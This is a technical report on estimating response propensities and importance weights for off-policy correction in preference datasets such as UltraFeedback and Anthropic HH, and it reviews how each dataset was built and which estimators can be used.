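# Estimating how likely each response was in preference datasets that mix many models and kept no probabilities

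## What a propensity is and why reweighting needs one

A preference dataset contains prompts, each with two or more responses and a judgment about which response is better. Developers use these datasets to steer language models toward answers that people prefer. They either fit a reward model, which scores responses, or train the language model directly on the comparisons. Some of the best-known datasets combine responses from many sources. UltraFeedback has responses from a wide range of language models, and Anthropic's HH ("helpful and harmless") dialogues come from several of the company's AI assistants. Nobody recorded, for either dataset, how probable each response was when its source produced it.

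A response's propensity is how likely it was to be generated. An analyst needs it to use data from one source in place of data from another, because the usual correction, importance weighting, divides by it. These datasets didn't record propensities, so the analyst has to estimate them.

### Policies and token probabilities

A policy is a rule that gives each possible response y a probability π(y|x) for a given prompt x. A language model with fixed sampling settings is a policy. A group of human writers is also a policy in principle, although nobody can query the group for its probabilities.

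A language model builds its response one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the sampler picks one. The probability of the whole response is therefore a product, in which each factor depends on the prompt and on the tokens so far:

π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) · π(y₂|x, y₁) · … · π(y_T|x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, counts the marker that ends the response as the last of the T tokens. Without the marker's probability, the product is the probability that a response begins with these words, which is larger than the probability that it contains only these words.

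Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of France and the response is "Paris." If the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.8, the full stop 0.5 and the end marker 0.9, the response has probability 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.36. In practice, software adds the logarithms of these probabilities instead of multiplying the probabilities themselves. Here the sum is −0.223 − 0.693 − 0.105 = −1.02, and e to the power −1.02 is 0.36.

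Longer responses require logarithms. A 200-token response whose tokens each have probability 0.7 has a log-probability of about −71, which is a probability near 10⁻³¹. At 1,000 tokens the probability is near 10⁻¹⁵⁵, too small for a 32-bit floating-point number to represent. Even a good response in ordinary wording can have a very low probability, because there are so many ways to write 200 tokens.

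### Behavior, target and reference policies

Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, studied how to learn from the logs of systems such as search engines and ad servers. Each log entry holds an input, the output the system chose, the user's feedback, and the probability with which the system chose that output, which they call the propensity. A preference dataset looks much like one of these logs without the propensities.

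The behavior policy, μ, is the process that produced the responses in the dataset. The propensity of a recorded response y is μ(y|x), its probability under μ given the prompt x. The target policy, π, is the one whose responses the analyst wants the data to represent, often the model being trained. The reference policy, π_ref, is a fixed model, and the training procedure penalizes the new model for departing from it. One model can fill several of these roles.

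In the textbook version of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), one model fills all of these roles. First, supervised fine-tuning trains a pretrained model to imitate good example answers. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard pipeline, in which the fine-tuned model then generates the pairs that people compare. The same model is also the fixed anchor for the penalty and supplies the starting parameters for the model in training. At the first training step, μ, π and π_ref are the same distribution and every ratio between them equals 1, so a paper on this setup can use one symbol for all three without error.

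Training makes the target policy differ from the behavior and reference policies, and with a public dataset those two also differ from each other. When a developer fine-tunes their own small model on UltraFeedback, the behavior policy is the pool of models that wrote the UltraFeedback responses, the reference policy is the developer's starting checkpoint, and the target policy is the model as training updates it. The starting checkpoint may not have written any of the responses in the data.

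Rafailov and colleagues consider the case in which the model behind a dataset is unavailable. They train a reference policy to maximize the likelihood of the preferred responses, which brings π_ref closer to the data but does not recover the behavior policy μ. The behavior policy also generated the rejected responses, and a model fitted only to the preferred ones will tend to assign the rejected ones the wrong probabilities.

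Terminology varies across papers. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses separate symbols for the data-generating policy, the learned policy and the reference policy, and allows the two responses in a pair to come from different policies. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses "reference policy" for whatever generated the responses, and notes that it may be unknown or a mixed set of models. Its method uses one estimated distribution as both the denominator of a weight and the anchor of the penalty. In this report's notation, the denominator is an estimate of μ and the anchor is π_ref.

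### The Bradley–Terry model and the two losses

Most training on preference pairs rests on the Bradley–Terry model, an assumption about how judgments arise. Every response has a hidden reward r(x,y), and the chance that a judge prefers y₁ to y₂ depends only on the difference:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 0.5, and a lead of 1 gives about 0.73. Only differences in reward matter, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change the probabilities. Real judges may not fit the model. Xu and colleagues object that it requires preferences to be transitive and independent of context, and they cite evidence that human preferences often are neither.

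A reward model r_φ, with parameters φ, is a network that learns to imitate the hidden reward. Call the preferred response in a pair y_w (the winner) and the other y_l (the loser). The reward-model loss is

L_RM(φ) = −E[ log σ( r_φ(x,y_w) − r_φ(x,y_l) ) ]

where E stands for the average over the pairs in the dataset. The loss is small when the network scores winners well above losers. No policy appears inside the brackets. The behavior policy enters through the average, since μ determined which pairs there are to average over.

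In classical RLHF a second stage trains the language model π_θ, with parameters θ, to earn a high score without straying far. It maximizes the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence of π_θ from π_ref, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. A larger β means a shorter leash. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, merges the two stages. Its starting point is that the penalized problem has a known exact solution:

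π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x,y)/β ) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities for prompt x sum to 1. Computing it would take a sum over all possible responses, so the formula is of little direct use. But taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β log( π_opt(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

and the awkward last term is the same for both responses in a pair. It cancels when the Bradley–Terry model takes the difference. Putting the trainable model π_θ in place of π_opt then yields a loss with no separate reward model:

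L_DPO(θ) = −E[ log σ( β log( π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) ) ]

Suppose β is 0.1 and, relative to the reference policy, training has raised the winner's log-probability by 2 and lowered the loser's by 1. The difference is 3. Multiplying by β gives 0.3, and σ(0.3) is 0.57, so the loss for this pair is −log σ(0.3), or 0.55. Before training, when π_θ equals π_ref, the loss is log 2, or 0.69.

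The DPO loss contains the reference policy but no behavior policy. The ratio π_θ/π_ref appears inside the logarithm as an implied reward. It resembles an importance weight, but it would be the same if the responses had come from somewhere else. Calandriello and colleagues include a behavior policy, μ, when they write the objective, but only as the source of the samples. Rafailov and colleagues describe the DPO update as including a "per-example importance weight", by which they mean a factor that grows when the model ranks a pair the wrong way round. This factor is unrelated to how probable the responses were under the policy that generated them.

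### The importance weight

Although μ appears in neither loss, it still affects the reward model because each loss is averaged over pairs drawn from μ. The fitted model therefore does best on the sort of response that μ produced often. This would do no harm, at least on responses that μ can produce, if the data were unlimited and the network could represent the true human reward exactly. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, assume, more realistically, that the network is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters gives the true reward. The best fit then depends on which responses dominate the data. As the trained policy drifts from the one that wrote the pairs, the reward model becomes less accurate on the responses the policy now produces. Its scores can keep rising while human judgments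 of those responses stall or decline.

What the analyst would like is the average loss over responses from π. Collecting new responses and new judgments would provide it, at a price. Importance weighting gets it from the old data. For any quantity f(x,y), such as a loss,

average of f under π = Σ π(y|x) f(x,y)

= Σ μ(y|x) · [ π(y|x) / μ(y|x) ] · f(x,y) = average of w·f under μ

where the sums run over all responses y. The second line only multiplies and divides by μ(y|x). The ratio w = π(y|x)/μ(y|x) is the importance weight, and the propensity is its denominator.

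Take a prompt with just two possible responses, A and B:

| Response | Behavior policy | Target policy | Weight | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.6 | 3 | 0.7 |

Under the behavior policy the average loss is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.30. Under the target policy it is 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.50. If the behavior policy produces ten logged responses, eight of them A and two B, the weighted average is (8 × 0.5 × 0.2 + 2 × 3 × 0.7)/10 = 0.50, which matches the target policy's average. The two B responses supply most of that total, so the estimate is sensitive to how many B's are in the sample. With one B among the ten it would be 0.30, and with four it would be 0.90.

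Preference data come in pairs, and Ackermann and colleagues derive the weight for a pair whose responses are independent draws from one policy:

w(x, y_w, y_l) = π(y_w|x) π(y_l|x) / ( μ(y_w|x) μ(y_l|x) )

The probabilities of the prompt and of the judge's verdict appear in both the numerator and the denominator, so they cancel and leave only the policies, assuming that prompts are drawn and judged the same way in both settings. Weights for pairs are more spread out than weights for single responses. In the example, single weights run from 0.5 to 3, while pair weights run from 0.25 for two A's to 9 for two B's. Length widens the spread further, because a response's weight is a product of one ratio per token. If one model gives each token a probability of 0.70 and another gives it 0.69, their probabilities for a 200-token response differ by a factor of about 18.

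Ackermann and colleagues can compute these weights directly because their own fine-tuned model wrote the responses. They multiply each pair's term in the reward-model loss by its weight and refit the reward model as the policy changes. They prove that the weighted fit approaches the best available fit for the current policy as data accumulate, but they do not guarantee that RLHF as a whole then finds the best policy. The same weights work for DPO, where they multiply each pair's log σ term and leave π_ref unchanged.

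Weighted Preference Optimization, a variant of DPO, weights pairs by their probability under the current policy without dividing by their probability under the behavior policy μ. Ackermann and colleagues show that this adjustment is correct only if μ was uniform, with every response equally likely, but no ordinary language model is close to uniform.

Importance weighting cannot account for responses that μ never produces, even when μ's probabilities are known exactly. It requires μ(y|x) > 0 wherever π(y|x) > 0, so the support of μ, meaning the set of responses it can produce, must include the support of π. Suppose the behavior policy in the example had always answered A. Every logged response would be an A with weight 0.4, the weighted average would be 0.08, and more logs would not move it toward 0.50. Swaminathan and Joachims note that when the logging policy lacks full support, there are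 cases where learning stays suboptimal even with infinite data.

Language models meet this condition in theory, but sampling settings can break it. Ackermann and colleagues note that the softmax, the usual final step that turns a model's scores into probabilities, never outputs an exact zero, so every response has some chance. Sampling settings can make some of those probabilities zero: always taking the most likely token leaves one possible response per prompt, and many samplers discard unlikely tokens before choosing. Even a response that meets the condition may have a probability as low as 10⁻³¹ and almost never appear in a dataset. If it does appear, dividing by that probability can produce a weight that dominates the estimate. The error bound that Ackermann and colleagues prove grows in proportion to the largest weight. Swaminathan and Joachims cap the weights at a fixed maximum, which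 makes the estimate more stable but adds some bias.

### Feedback propensities

Some recent work on reward models uses "propensity" differently, to mean the probability that a user gives feedback on a response. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) define it this way in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, where they learn from actions such as clicks and copying. Users often copy a good factual answer but rarely copy casual conversation, even when they enjoy it, so not copying means different things in the two settings. *CausalRM* defines propensity the same way and uses it to reweight training examples.

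Both senses come from the propensity score, which the statisticians Paul Rosenbaum and Donald Rubin introduced in 1983 as the probability that a person receives a treatment, given that person's recorded characteristics. The "treatment" is the model's response in one sense and the user's decision to react in the other. The two probabilities are not interchangeable. A 200-token answer might have a generation probability of 10⁻³¹ and a 30% chance of drawing a click, and correcting for the click does not correct the mismatch between μ and π. Data logged from real users can need both corrections.

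You can't tell from a dataset's name which sense of "propensity" a paper uses. Wang and colleagues run experiments on UltraFeedback, which already has explicit ratings, so they make up a feedback propensity for each example and hide labels accordingly. These propensities are not estimates of how probable UltraFeedback's responses were under the models that wrote them.

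## What UltraFeedback, Anthropic HH and similar datasets recorded

A response's propensity depends on which model wrote it, what instructions that model saw, how the sampler picked tokens, and whether anyone discarded other candidates afterwards. An analyst should establish these facts before estimating anything, because using the wrong model or leaving out a system prompt can make the estimate for a long response wrong by many orders of magnitude. The facts tend to be scattered across a paper, a data release and the notes of whoever repackaged the data.

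When several sources contribute responses, the behavior policy is a mixture. Each source is a component, meaning a model with its settings or a group of human writers. A component's mixing weight, α, is the share of responses it contributes. A response's source label records which component wrote it. An analyst can handle one component at a time if source labels are available, but otherwise has to work with the whole mixture.

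A model sampled at two different settings counts as two components. The settings to look for are temperature, which controls how random the choice of tokens is, and top-p, a common rule for discarding unlikely tokens.

### The UltraFeedback pipeline

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *UltraFeedback*, describe how they built the dataset. They began with 63,967 instructions from six public collections. Some are questions that test for common misconceptions, some are conversations that people had with ChatGPT and shared, and many are standard language-processing tasks. For each instruction they drew four models at random from a pool of 17:

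- three commercial models: GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Bard
- ten models from the LLaMA family: two sizes of UltraLM, three of WizardLM, three of LLaMA2-Chat, Vicuna-33B and Alpaca-7B
- four others: MPT-30B-Chat, Falcon-40B-Instruct, StarChat and Pythia-12B

The team put a "principle" in each model's system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before the user's message. They wrote one principle by hand for each aspect of good behavior, such as honesty or helpfulness, and had GPT-4 write ten more similar ones. For each response, the software picked a principle at random from a set that depended on the instruction's source.

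GPT-4 then scored the responses from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. The team gave it all four responses to an instruction together to keep its scoring consistent. In a separate step, GPT-4 wrote a critique of each response and gave it an overall score from 1 to 10.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *UltraFeedback* page presents the release as a grid of models and prompts, with each response under the name of its model. Those names are less specific than the ones in the paper. Cui and colleagues list WizardLM-7B-v1.1, for example, where the grid has only "wizardlm-7b", so the analyst needs both sources to find the right model. The paper gives no version for GPT-4 or Bard, and their owners updated both over time.

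If the random draws were uniform, each model has a mixing weight of 1/17 (5.9%), or about 15,050 responses. Counting the labels would confirm this. Four responses to each of 63,967 instructions would make 255,868, but Cui and colleagues report 255,864, so one instruction seems to have been dropped. That loss is harmless, but doing the same arithmetic early would reveal a larger one.

Cui and colleagues write that four different models answered each instruction. The Stanford grid, which has 17 models and 63,932 prompts with 24% of the cells filled, allows a rough check. Four distinct models per prompt would fill 4/17 of the cells, or 23.5%. Independent draws, which could pick the same model twice for a prompt, would fill about 21.5%. If the 24% is rounded to the nearest percent, no more than about one prompt in 200 can have a repeated model. Ruling out repeats entirely would require counting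 the distinct model names for every prompt in the file.

### Principles and sampling settings

The principle is easy to overlook because it is in the system prompt, not the instruction. One of the handwritten principles tells the model to end its answer with a confidence level, as a percentage. A last line of "Confidence: 80%" is likely with that principle in the system prompt and very unlikely without it, so an analyst who scores the response using the instruction alone will greatly underestimate how likely the response was.

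The principles also multiply the number of components, since eleven principles for a single aspect, combined with 17 models, already make 187. If a copy of the dataset includes the principle used for each response, the analyst can condition on it. Otherwise, the next best option is to average over the principles the team might have used for that kind of instruction. The full system prompt is more useful than the name of the aspect because the eleven versions are worded differently.

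The UltraFeedback paper doesn't give the temperature or top-p used to generate the responses in the dataset, though it gives both for other experiments. Cui and colleagues used a temperature of 1 and no truncation when they had UltraLM-13B generate 16 answers to each question in a benchmark, and a temperature of 0.7 when they compared finished models. UltraLM-13B is also one of the 17 models in the pool, but nothing in the paper connects either temperature to its responses in the dataset. The code that generated the responses is the place to look for these settings and for any length limit, which matters because a response that hit the limit has no end marker.

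### How the binarized version chooses pairs

Many people who train on UltraFeedback use a binarized version, which keeps only two of the four responses to each prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023), in *Zephyr*, made it to train a small chat model with DPO. They took the response with the highest mean score as "chosen" and picked one of the other three at random as "rejected". They preferred a random choice to the lowest-scoring response because it gave more variety and made the training task harder. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) and *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) describe the same rule, and the second reports 61,100 training pairs and 2,000 test pairs.

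The binarized version of UltraFeedback selects pairs using GPT-4's scores after the models have written their responses, so whether a pair appears depends on its label. Suppose the four responses to a prompt have mean scores of 4.5, 4.0, 3.5 and 2.0. Of the six possible pairs, the three that include the top response each have a one-in-three chance of appearing, and the other three can't appear at all. GPT-4 clearly preferred the response scored 4.0 to the one scored 2.0, but the binarized version will never contain that comparison. If GPT-4 had given the second response 4.75 instead of 4.0, the three eligible pairs would have been the ones that include the second response.

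The weights in the previous section are based on the assumption that the two responses in a pair are drawn independently from the behavior policy. That assumption is false here, even when every model's probabilities are known exactly.

Selection changes the mixing weights too. The top response is always kept, and each of the others is kept one time in three. A model that had the top response every time it was drawn would therefore supply 11.8% of the responses in the binarized version, and one that never did would supply 3.9%, although each supplied 5.9% of the original pool. Real models fall in between. On the Stanford page, GPT-4 has the highest average score, 4.50 out of 5, and Pythia-12B and Falcon-40B-Instruct tie for the lowest at 2.60. Selection also keeps each model's better responses more often than its worse ones, so the GPT-4 responses in the binarized data are not a random sample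 of what GPT-4 wrote.

Two details of the rule need checking in the code. The first is how it handles ties. Tunstall and colleagues describe the rejected response in one passage as one of the remaining three, and in another as a random lower-scoring one. If two responses tie for first place, the first wording allows them to form a pair and the second does not. Ties don't seem to be rare. Cui and colleagues trained a reward model on every usable pair, and got 340,025 from about 383,800 possible ones. A pair with equal scores has no winner, so ties probably account for most of the missing 11%.

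It also matters which score the rule used. Tunstall and colleagues refer to the mean, which suggests the average of the four ratings, but the dataset also has an overall score from the critique step, and the two can rank responses differently. Using any single score means settling conflicts between the ratings. *Helpful or Safe?*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, examines this for binarized UltraFeedback and argues that where helpfulness and safety conflict, the label reflects a choice between them. That choice helps determine which responses are in the data.

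Because GPT-4 scored four responses side by side, its verdict on a pair may also depend on the two responses that the binarized version leaves out. The most useful repair available is to match prompts and texts to the full dataset. This restores all the candidates and their source labels and, with the scores, gives the exact chance that each candidate had of being kept. Later users sometimes add filters. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence*, for instance, also removed examples longer than 2,048 tokens. A length filter is easier to deal with than selection by score, because anyone can reproduce it from the text.

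The choice of pairs can have only a small effect on the trained model. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) compares ways of choosing pairs on the same prompts. With DPO, random pairs raised the average score on four benchmarks by 0.046, and the UltraFeedback rule raised it by 0.036. With IPO and SimPO, two relatives of DPO, the UltraFeedback rule did slightly better than random pairs, with gains of 0.135 versus 0.123 for IPO and 0.181 versus 0.166 for SimPO. These comparisons cover only ordinary training, and someone who wants to reweight the pairs still has to account for how they were chosen.

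### Anthropic HH

To collect the HH data, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, hired crowdworkers to chat with Anthropic's models about anything they liked. At each turn the worker saw two responses, picked one, and continued the conversation from it. For the helpfulness data, workers picked the more helpful and honest response. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke bad behavior and picked the more harmful response, so an analyst should check whether the preferred label in a given copy marks the more harmful or the less harmful response.

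Nearly all the responses came from 52-billion-parameter models of three kinds. The first was a language model that Anthropic had trained, using context distillation, to behave as though a prompt of good example conversations preceded every chat. The second was the same model with rejection sampling (best-of-n), in which the model wrote several candidates, usually 16, and the worker saw only the one that a preference model (Anthropic's name for a reward model) scored highest. The third was a series of models trained with RLHF, which the team replaced about once a week for five weeks.

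Bai and colleagues divide the comparisons to match:

| Collection stage | Models | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Context-distilled model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Rejection sampling | Best of several candidates, usually 16 | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Online | Succession of RLHF models | 22,000 | none |

Rejection sampling is the largest stage of the helpfulness data, at 44%. In this stage, the model had to generate a response and a preference model then had to choose it over the other candidates, so the response's propensity differs from the model's probability of generating it. The preference model was trained on the base comparisons, so workers' early judgments influenced which responses later workers saw.

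Response quality differs between the stages of HH. Bai and colleagues scored held-out responses with their final preference model, and the scores rose from the base stage to rejection sampling and again to the online stage. That model's preferences matched the workers' choices in 74% of base comparisons, 70% of rejection-sampling comparisons and 67% of online ones, because two good responses are harder to tell apart. Treating HH as the output of one typical Anthropic model would ignore these differences.

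These comparisons were also selected by label, because Bai and colleagues dropped those in which workers had marked the weakest level of preference. Pairs of nearly equal quality are therefore rarer in the data than among the pairs workers saw. Each conversation continued from the response the worker had picked, so the earlier responses in its history are all preferred ones or, in the harmlessness data, the more harmful ones. The probability of a response given its history can still be computed, but a new model talking to the same people would end up in different conversations. The pair weight in the previous section assumed that prompts arise in the same way under both policies.

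According to the paper, language models wrote all the responses used to train the preference models. Anthropic also hired professional writers to play the assistant, but for a separate evaluation.

Bai and colleagues report less about sampling. They mention that they stopped using top-p truncation when comparing versions of their models, after finding that workers preferred the RLHF models' responses without it. Those comparisons went into the training data. They don't say whether they used top-p for the rest of the collection, and they don't give a temperature. They give a limit of 128 tokens per response for the reinforcement-learning runs, but none for the workers' chat interface.

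Much of this detail is missing from the data that people train on. PyTorch's *torchtune.datasets.hh rlhf helpful dataset* page documents a loader for a processed copy of the helpfulness data, and the loader expects two columns, "chosen" and "rejected". The columns don't show which model wrote a response, whether it was the model's only attempt or the best of 16, or whether both responses came from the same model. Bai and colleagues note that the two responses sometimes came from different models.

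A copy that keeps the three stages separate is much more useful. Only one model wrote responses in the base stage, which covers 86,000 of the 162,000 comparisons, so the stage name identifies the source. For the rejection-sampling stage, the name identifies only the procedure, and the number of candidates is uncertain. For the online stage, it identifies only a period of several weeks in which the models changed and some were in use at the same time. Copies that pool the stages probably contain all three, because Cui and colleagues counted 118,263 pairs in the public helpfulness data they used to train their reward model, and the three stages in the table add up to 118,000.

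### Better records and longer chains

OpenAI's summarization data shows that keeping source labels is not difficult. The release for *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) contains more than 64,000 human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. According to the documentation in OpenAI's *summarize from feedback* repository, each summary has a "policy" field that names whatever produced it. The record also includes the worker's choice, an anonymous code for the worker, the batch, and often a confidence rating.

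Some of these summaries have the policy name "ref", short for reference, which means a person wrote them to go with the post. The label lets an analyst set such summaries aside or model them separately, but it can't supply a propensity, since nobody can query the writers for one. Even when the name identifies a model, the analyst still needs the model itself and its sampling settings to calculate a propensity.

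Newer datasets often combine older ones, which adds further rounds of selection. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) built UltraMix from five public preference datasets, including UltraFeedback. They labeled every pair by task, difficulty and prompt quality, and scored both responses with a separate reward model. In four of the five datasets, the reward model scored the preferred response higher in only 70–80% of pairs. They used the labels and scores to filter out pairs that looked noisy or redundant, leaving a mix 30% smaller than the largest of the five datasets.

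An UltraFeedback pair in UltraMix has thus passed two rounds of scoring, first by GPT-4 and then by a reward model whose scores often conflicted with GPT-4's. Djuhera and colleagues published their annotations for all five source datasets, so an analyst can study what the second round removed. The annotations do not identify which model wrote each response, so the analyst has to trace each pair back to its source dataset and can learn only what that dataset recorded.

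In the table below, "recoverable" means the fact takes extra work to get, such as matching two files or finding the original code, and "lost" means neither the papers nor the usual copies of the data include it.

| Dataset | Known | Recoverable | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, all four responses | The 17 models; which one wrote each response; GPT-4's scores | Each response's principle, if the copy includes it; sampling settings, if the generation code shows them | Exact versions of GPT-4 and Bard |
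| UltraFeedback, binarized | The rule for choosing pairs, except for ties | Source labels and the two missing responses, by matching to the full dataset | The same model versions |
| Anthropic HH | The three kinds of model; the size of each stage; that models wrote all the responses | The stage of each comparison, if the copy keeps stages apart | Which online model wrote a response; the number of candidates in each best-of-n choice; temperature |
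| TL;DR summary comparisons | The policy name for each summary; worker, batch and choice | Model propensities, given the named model and its settings | Propensities of human-written summaries |
| UltraMix | The five source datasets; the signals used for filtering | Source labels, where the original dataset has them | Anything the original dataset failed to record |

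## Which probability belongs in the denominator

Suppose an analyst knows that Vicuna-33B wrote a particular UltraFeedback response and can compute its probability under each of the 17 models in the pool. The denominator of the response's importance weight could be its probability under Vicuna-33B or its average probability over all 17 models, any of which could have been given the prompt. Each choice gives the right answer on average, under its own conditions, but estimates that use the average over models usually vary less. Pairs need more care because a pair's probability also depends on how the dataset's builders chose the two models.

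### Two valid weights

Let μ_j be the policy of component j, α_j its mixing weight, and K the number of components. If component j wrote the response y, the two candidate weights are

component weight = π(y|x) / μ_j(y|x)

mixture weight = π(y|x) / μ(y|x), where μ(y|x) = α₁μ₁(y|x) + … + α_K μ_K(y|x)

*Effective Evaluation Using Logged Bandit Feedback from Multiple Loggers* (Agarwal, Basu and colleagues, 2017) compares the two denominators for systems such as ad servers, whose logs often span several versions of a policy. It calls the resulting estimators "naive" and "balanced".

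An estimator is unbiased if its average over many repetitions of the data collection equals the true value. Within one component, the component weight is ordinary importance weighting. Responses occur with probability μ_j(y|x), which cancels the same probability in the denominator. Each component's responses give an unbiased estimate on their own, and so do the pooled data, as long as every component covers the target policy, meaning that it can produce every response the target policy can.

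The mixture weight gives the right answer only with all the components' responses added up in proportion to their shares. The total probability of a response is then μ(y|x), which cancels the denominator. So only the mixture as a whole has to cover the target policy.

In an extreme case, model A always answers "Paris." and model B always answers "It is Paris." Each wrote half the data, and the target policy gives each answer half the time. The losses on the two answers are 0.2 and 0.6, so the true average is 0.4. Component weights divide the target probability by the probability under the model that wrote the response. Each is 0.5/1 = 0.5, which gives an estimate of 0.2, and more data won't change it. Mixture weights divide by the response's probability under the whole mix of models, so each is 0.5/0.5 = 1 and the estimate is 0.4.

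### Why the mixture is usually steadier

Even when every component covers the target, the component weight is noisier. In an example from Agarwal and colleagues, the target policy picks a high-reward output with probability 0.8. One logging policy picks it with probability 0.2 and another with probability 0.9, and each contributes one log entry. The output's component weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4 if the first policy produced it and 0.8/0.9 = 0.89 if the second did. Its mixture probability is 0.55, so its mixture weight is 0.8/0.55 = 1.45 in both cases. The variance of the estimate across repetitions is 64.27 with component weights and 12.43 with mixture weights.

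The 1.45 is a weighted average of 4 and 0.89. Given that the output appeared, there is an 18% chance that the first policy produced it and an 82% chance that the second did, and 0.18 × 4 + 0.82 × 0.89 = 1.45. The mixture weight therefore doesn't depend on which source happened to write the response. Agarwal and colleagues prove that its variance is never larger than that of the component weight when every component covers the target. In the literature on sampling from several distributions, the mixture denominator is called the balance heuristic, and *Advances in Importance Sampling* (2021) notes that the two variances are equal only if all the distributions are the same.

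Component weights can have enormously higher variance than mixture weights when the sources rarely produce the same things. *Generalized Multiple Importance Sampling* (Elvira, Martino and colleagues, 2015) gives an example with two bell curves centered at −3 and 3, and a target that is an equal blend of the two. One draw from each curve is used to estimate a quantity whose true value is 1. Every mixture weight is exactly 1, so the variance is zero. With component weights, the variance is about 5.4 × 10¹⁴, because almost every draw has a weight near 0.5 and the other half of the true value comes from draws so rare that they would practically never appear.

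Long responses from different language models are like those bell curves. Suppose models A and B each wrote half a dataset, and a response has log-probability −140 under A and −150 under B. Its mixture log-probability is −140.7. If A wrote it, the mixture weight is about twice the component weight. If B wrote it, the component weight is about 11,000 times the mixture weight. B would write a response this much more probable under A less than once in 22,000 attempts, but one such response could dominate the component estimate.

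For typical responses, then, the choice mostly changes the weight by a factor of 1/α_j. If all components have equal shares, this factor is the same for every response and cancels when the analyst rescales the weights to average 1. With unequal shares, as in Anthropic HH, it does not cancel, so rescaled component weights count the larger sources too heavily.

The mixture also limits the damage from a component that is far from the target. Since μ(y|x) is at least α_j μ_j(y|x) for every component j, the mixture weight π/μ can't exceed π/μ_j divided by that component's share, α_j. One component that resembles the target and wrote a fair part of the data therefore keeps all the weights moderate. Component weights don't have this limit. He, Xia and colleagues (2019), in *Off-policy Learning for Multiple Loggers*, train new policies using component denominators, and their error bound grows with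 the largest ratio that any single logging policy can produce.

### The minimum-variance estimator

The mixture weight is not always the best available. In the example from Agarwal and colleagues, throwing away the entry from the first logging policy lowers the variance from 12.43 to 4.27. Keeping both entries but giving the second 98% of the influence lowers it to 4.19. This "weighted" estimator uses component denominators and gives less influence to sources with noisier weights. In their experiments, it did better than the mixture when the logging policies were very different, and worse when the policies were similar. Agarwal and colleagues couldn't find a rule for choosing between the two.

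Kallus, Saito and Uehara (2020), in *Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation from Multiple Logging Policies*, found an estimator at least as good as both. It keeps the mixture denominator and adds a prediction q(x,y) of the feedback that a response will receive. For each log entry with feedback r, it computes

[ π(y|x) / μ(y|x) ] · ( r − q(x,y) ) + average of q(x,·) under π

and then averages over entries. The weight now multiplies only the prediction error, so a large weight does less harm. For a language model, an analyst can approximate the last term by sampling new responses from π and predicting their feedback, with no new human judgments.

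Kallus and colleagues prove that, with the true average feedback as q, this has the lowest variance in a large class of unbiased estimators, including those that treat each source differently. With n entries, the minimum is V/n, where

V = average under μ of (π/μ)² σ²(x,y) + variance across prompts of the target policy's average feedback

and σ²(x,y) is the noise in the feedback on one particular response. The formula contains no source labels. Once the analyst has the right mixture and the right prediction, knowing who wrote each response can't lower the variance further.

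In practice, labels still help an analyst work out μ, and they also help when the prediction is imperfect. Kallus and colleagues tested a version that accounts for the fixed number of entries per source when choosing q, and it had up to 45% less error than a version that ignored the sources.

The minimum stays the same when the logging policies are unknown. An analyst can reach it in large samples with estimates of μ and q, provided that both improve with more data and the product of their errors shrinks fast enough. The resulting estimator is also doubly robust, meaning that with suitable parametric models it converges to the true value if the model of either μ or q is correct. These theorems assume a fixed limit on how large 1/μ can be. That assumption is reasonable for a system that chooses among ten ads, but the theorems are of little use for a response with probability 10⁻³¹. They also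 apply to estimating a policy's average reward, not to training a reward model on pairs.

Another assumption is that earlier feedback didn't affect which models wrote the later responses. *Adaptive Budgeted Data Acquisition for Robust Off-Policy Evaluation from Multiple Loggers* (Biswas and Zhu, 2026) relaxes this by letting earlier results determine which policy to sample next. The mixture denominator remains valid in large samples, as long as each policy's share of the data stabilizes. But the policies in that paper are fixed, whereas Anthropic trained successive HH models on the judgments collected so far.

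### Known and estimated policies

Huh and Seo (2026), in *Variational Approach to Optimal IPS Estimator for Multi-logger Off-Policy Evaluation*, improve on the mixture estimator without predicting feedback. They add a correction built from the logging policies themselves:

c₁ · (1 − μ₁(y|x)/μ(y|x)) + … + c_K · (1 − μ_K(y|x)/μ(y|x))

The ratio μ_k/μ averages 1 under the mixture, so the correction averages zero and adds no bias. Huh and Seo choose the constants c₁ to c_K by solving a small system of linear equations, so that the correction cancels as much of the noise as possible.

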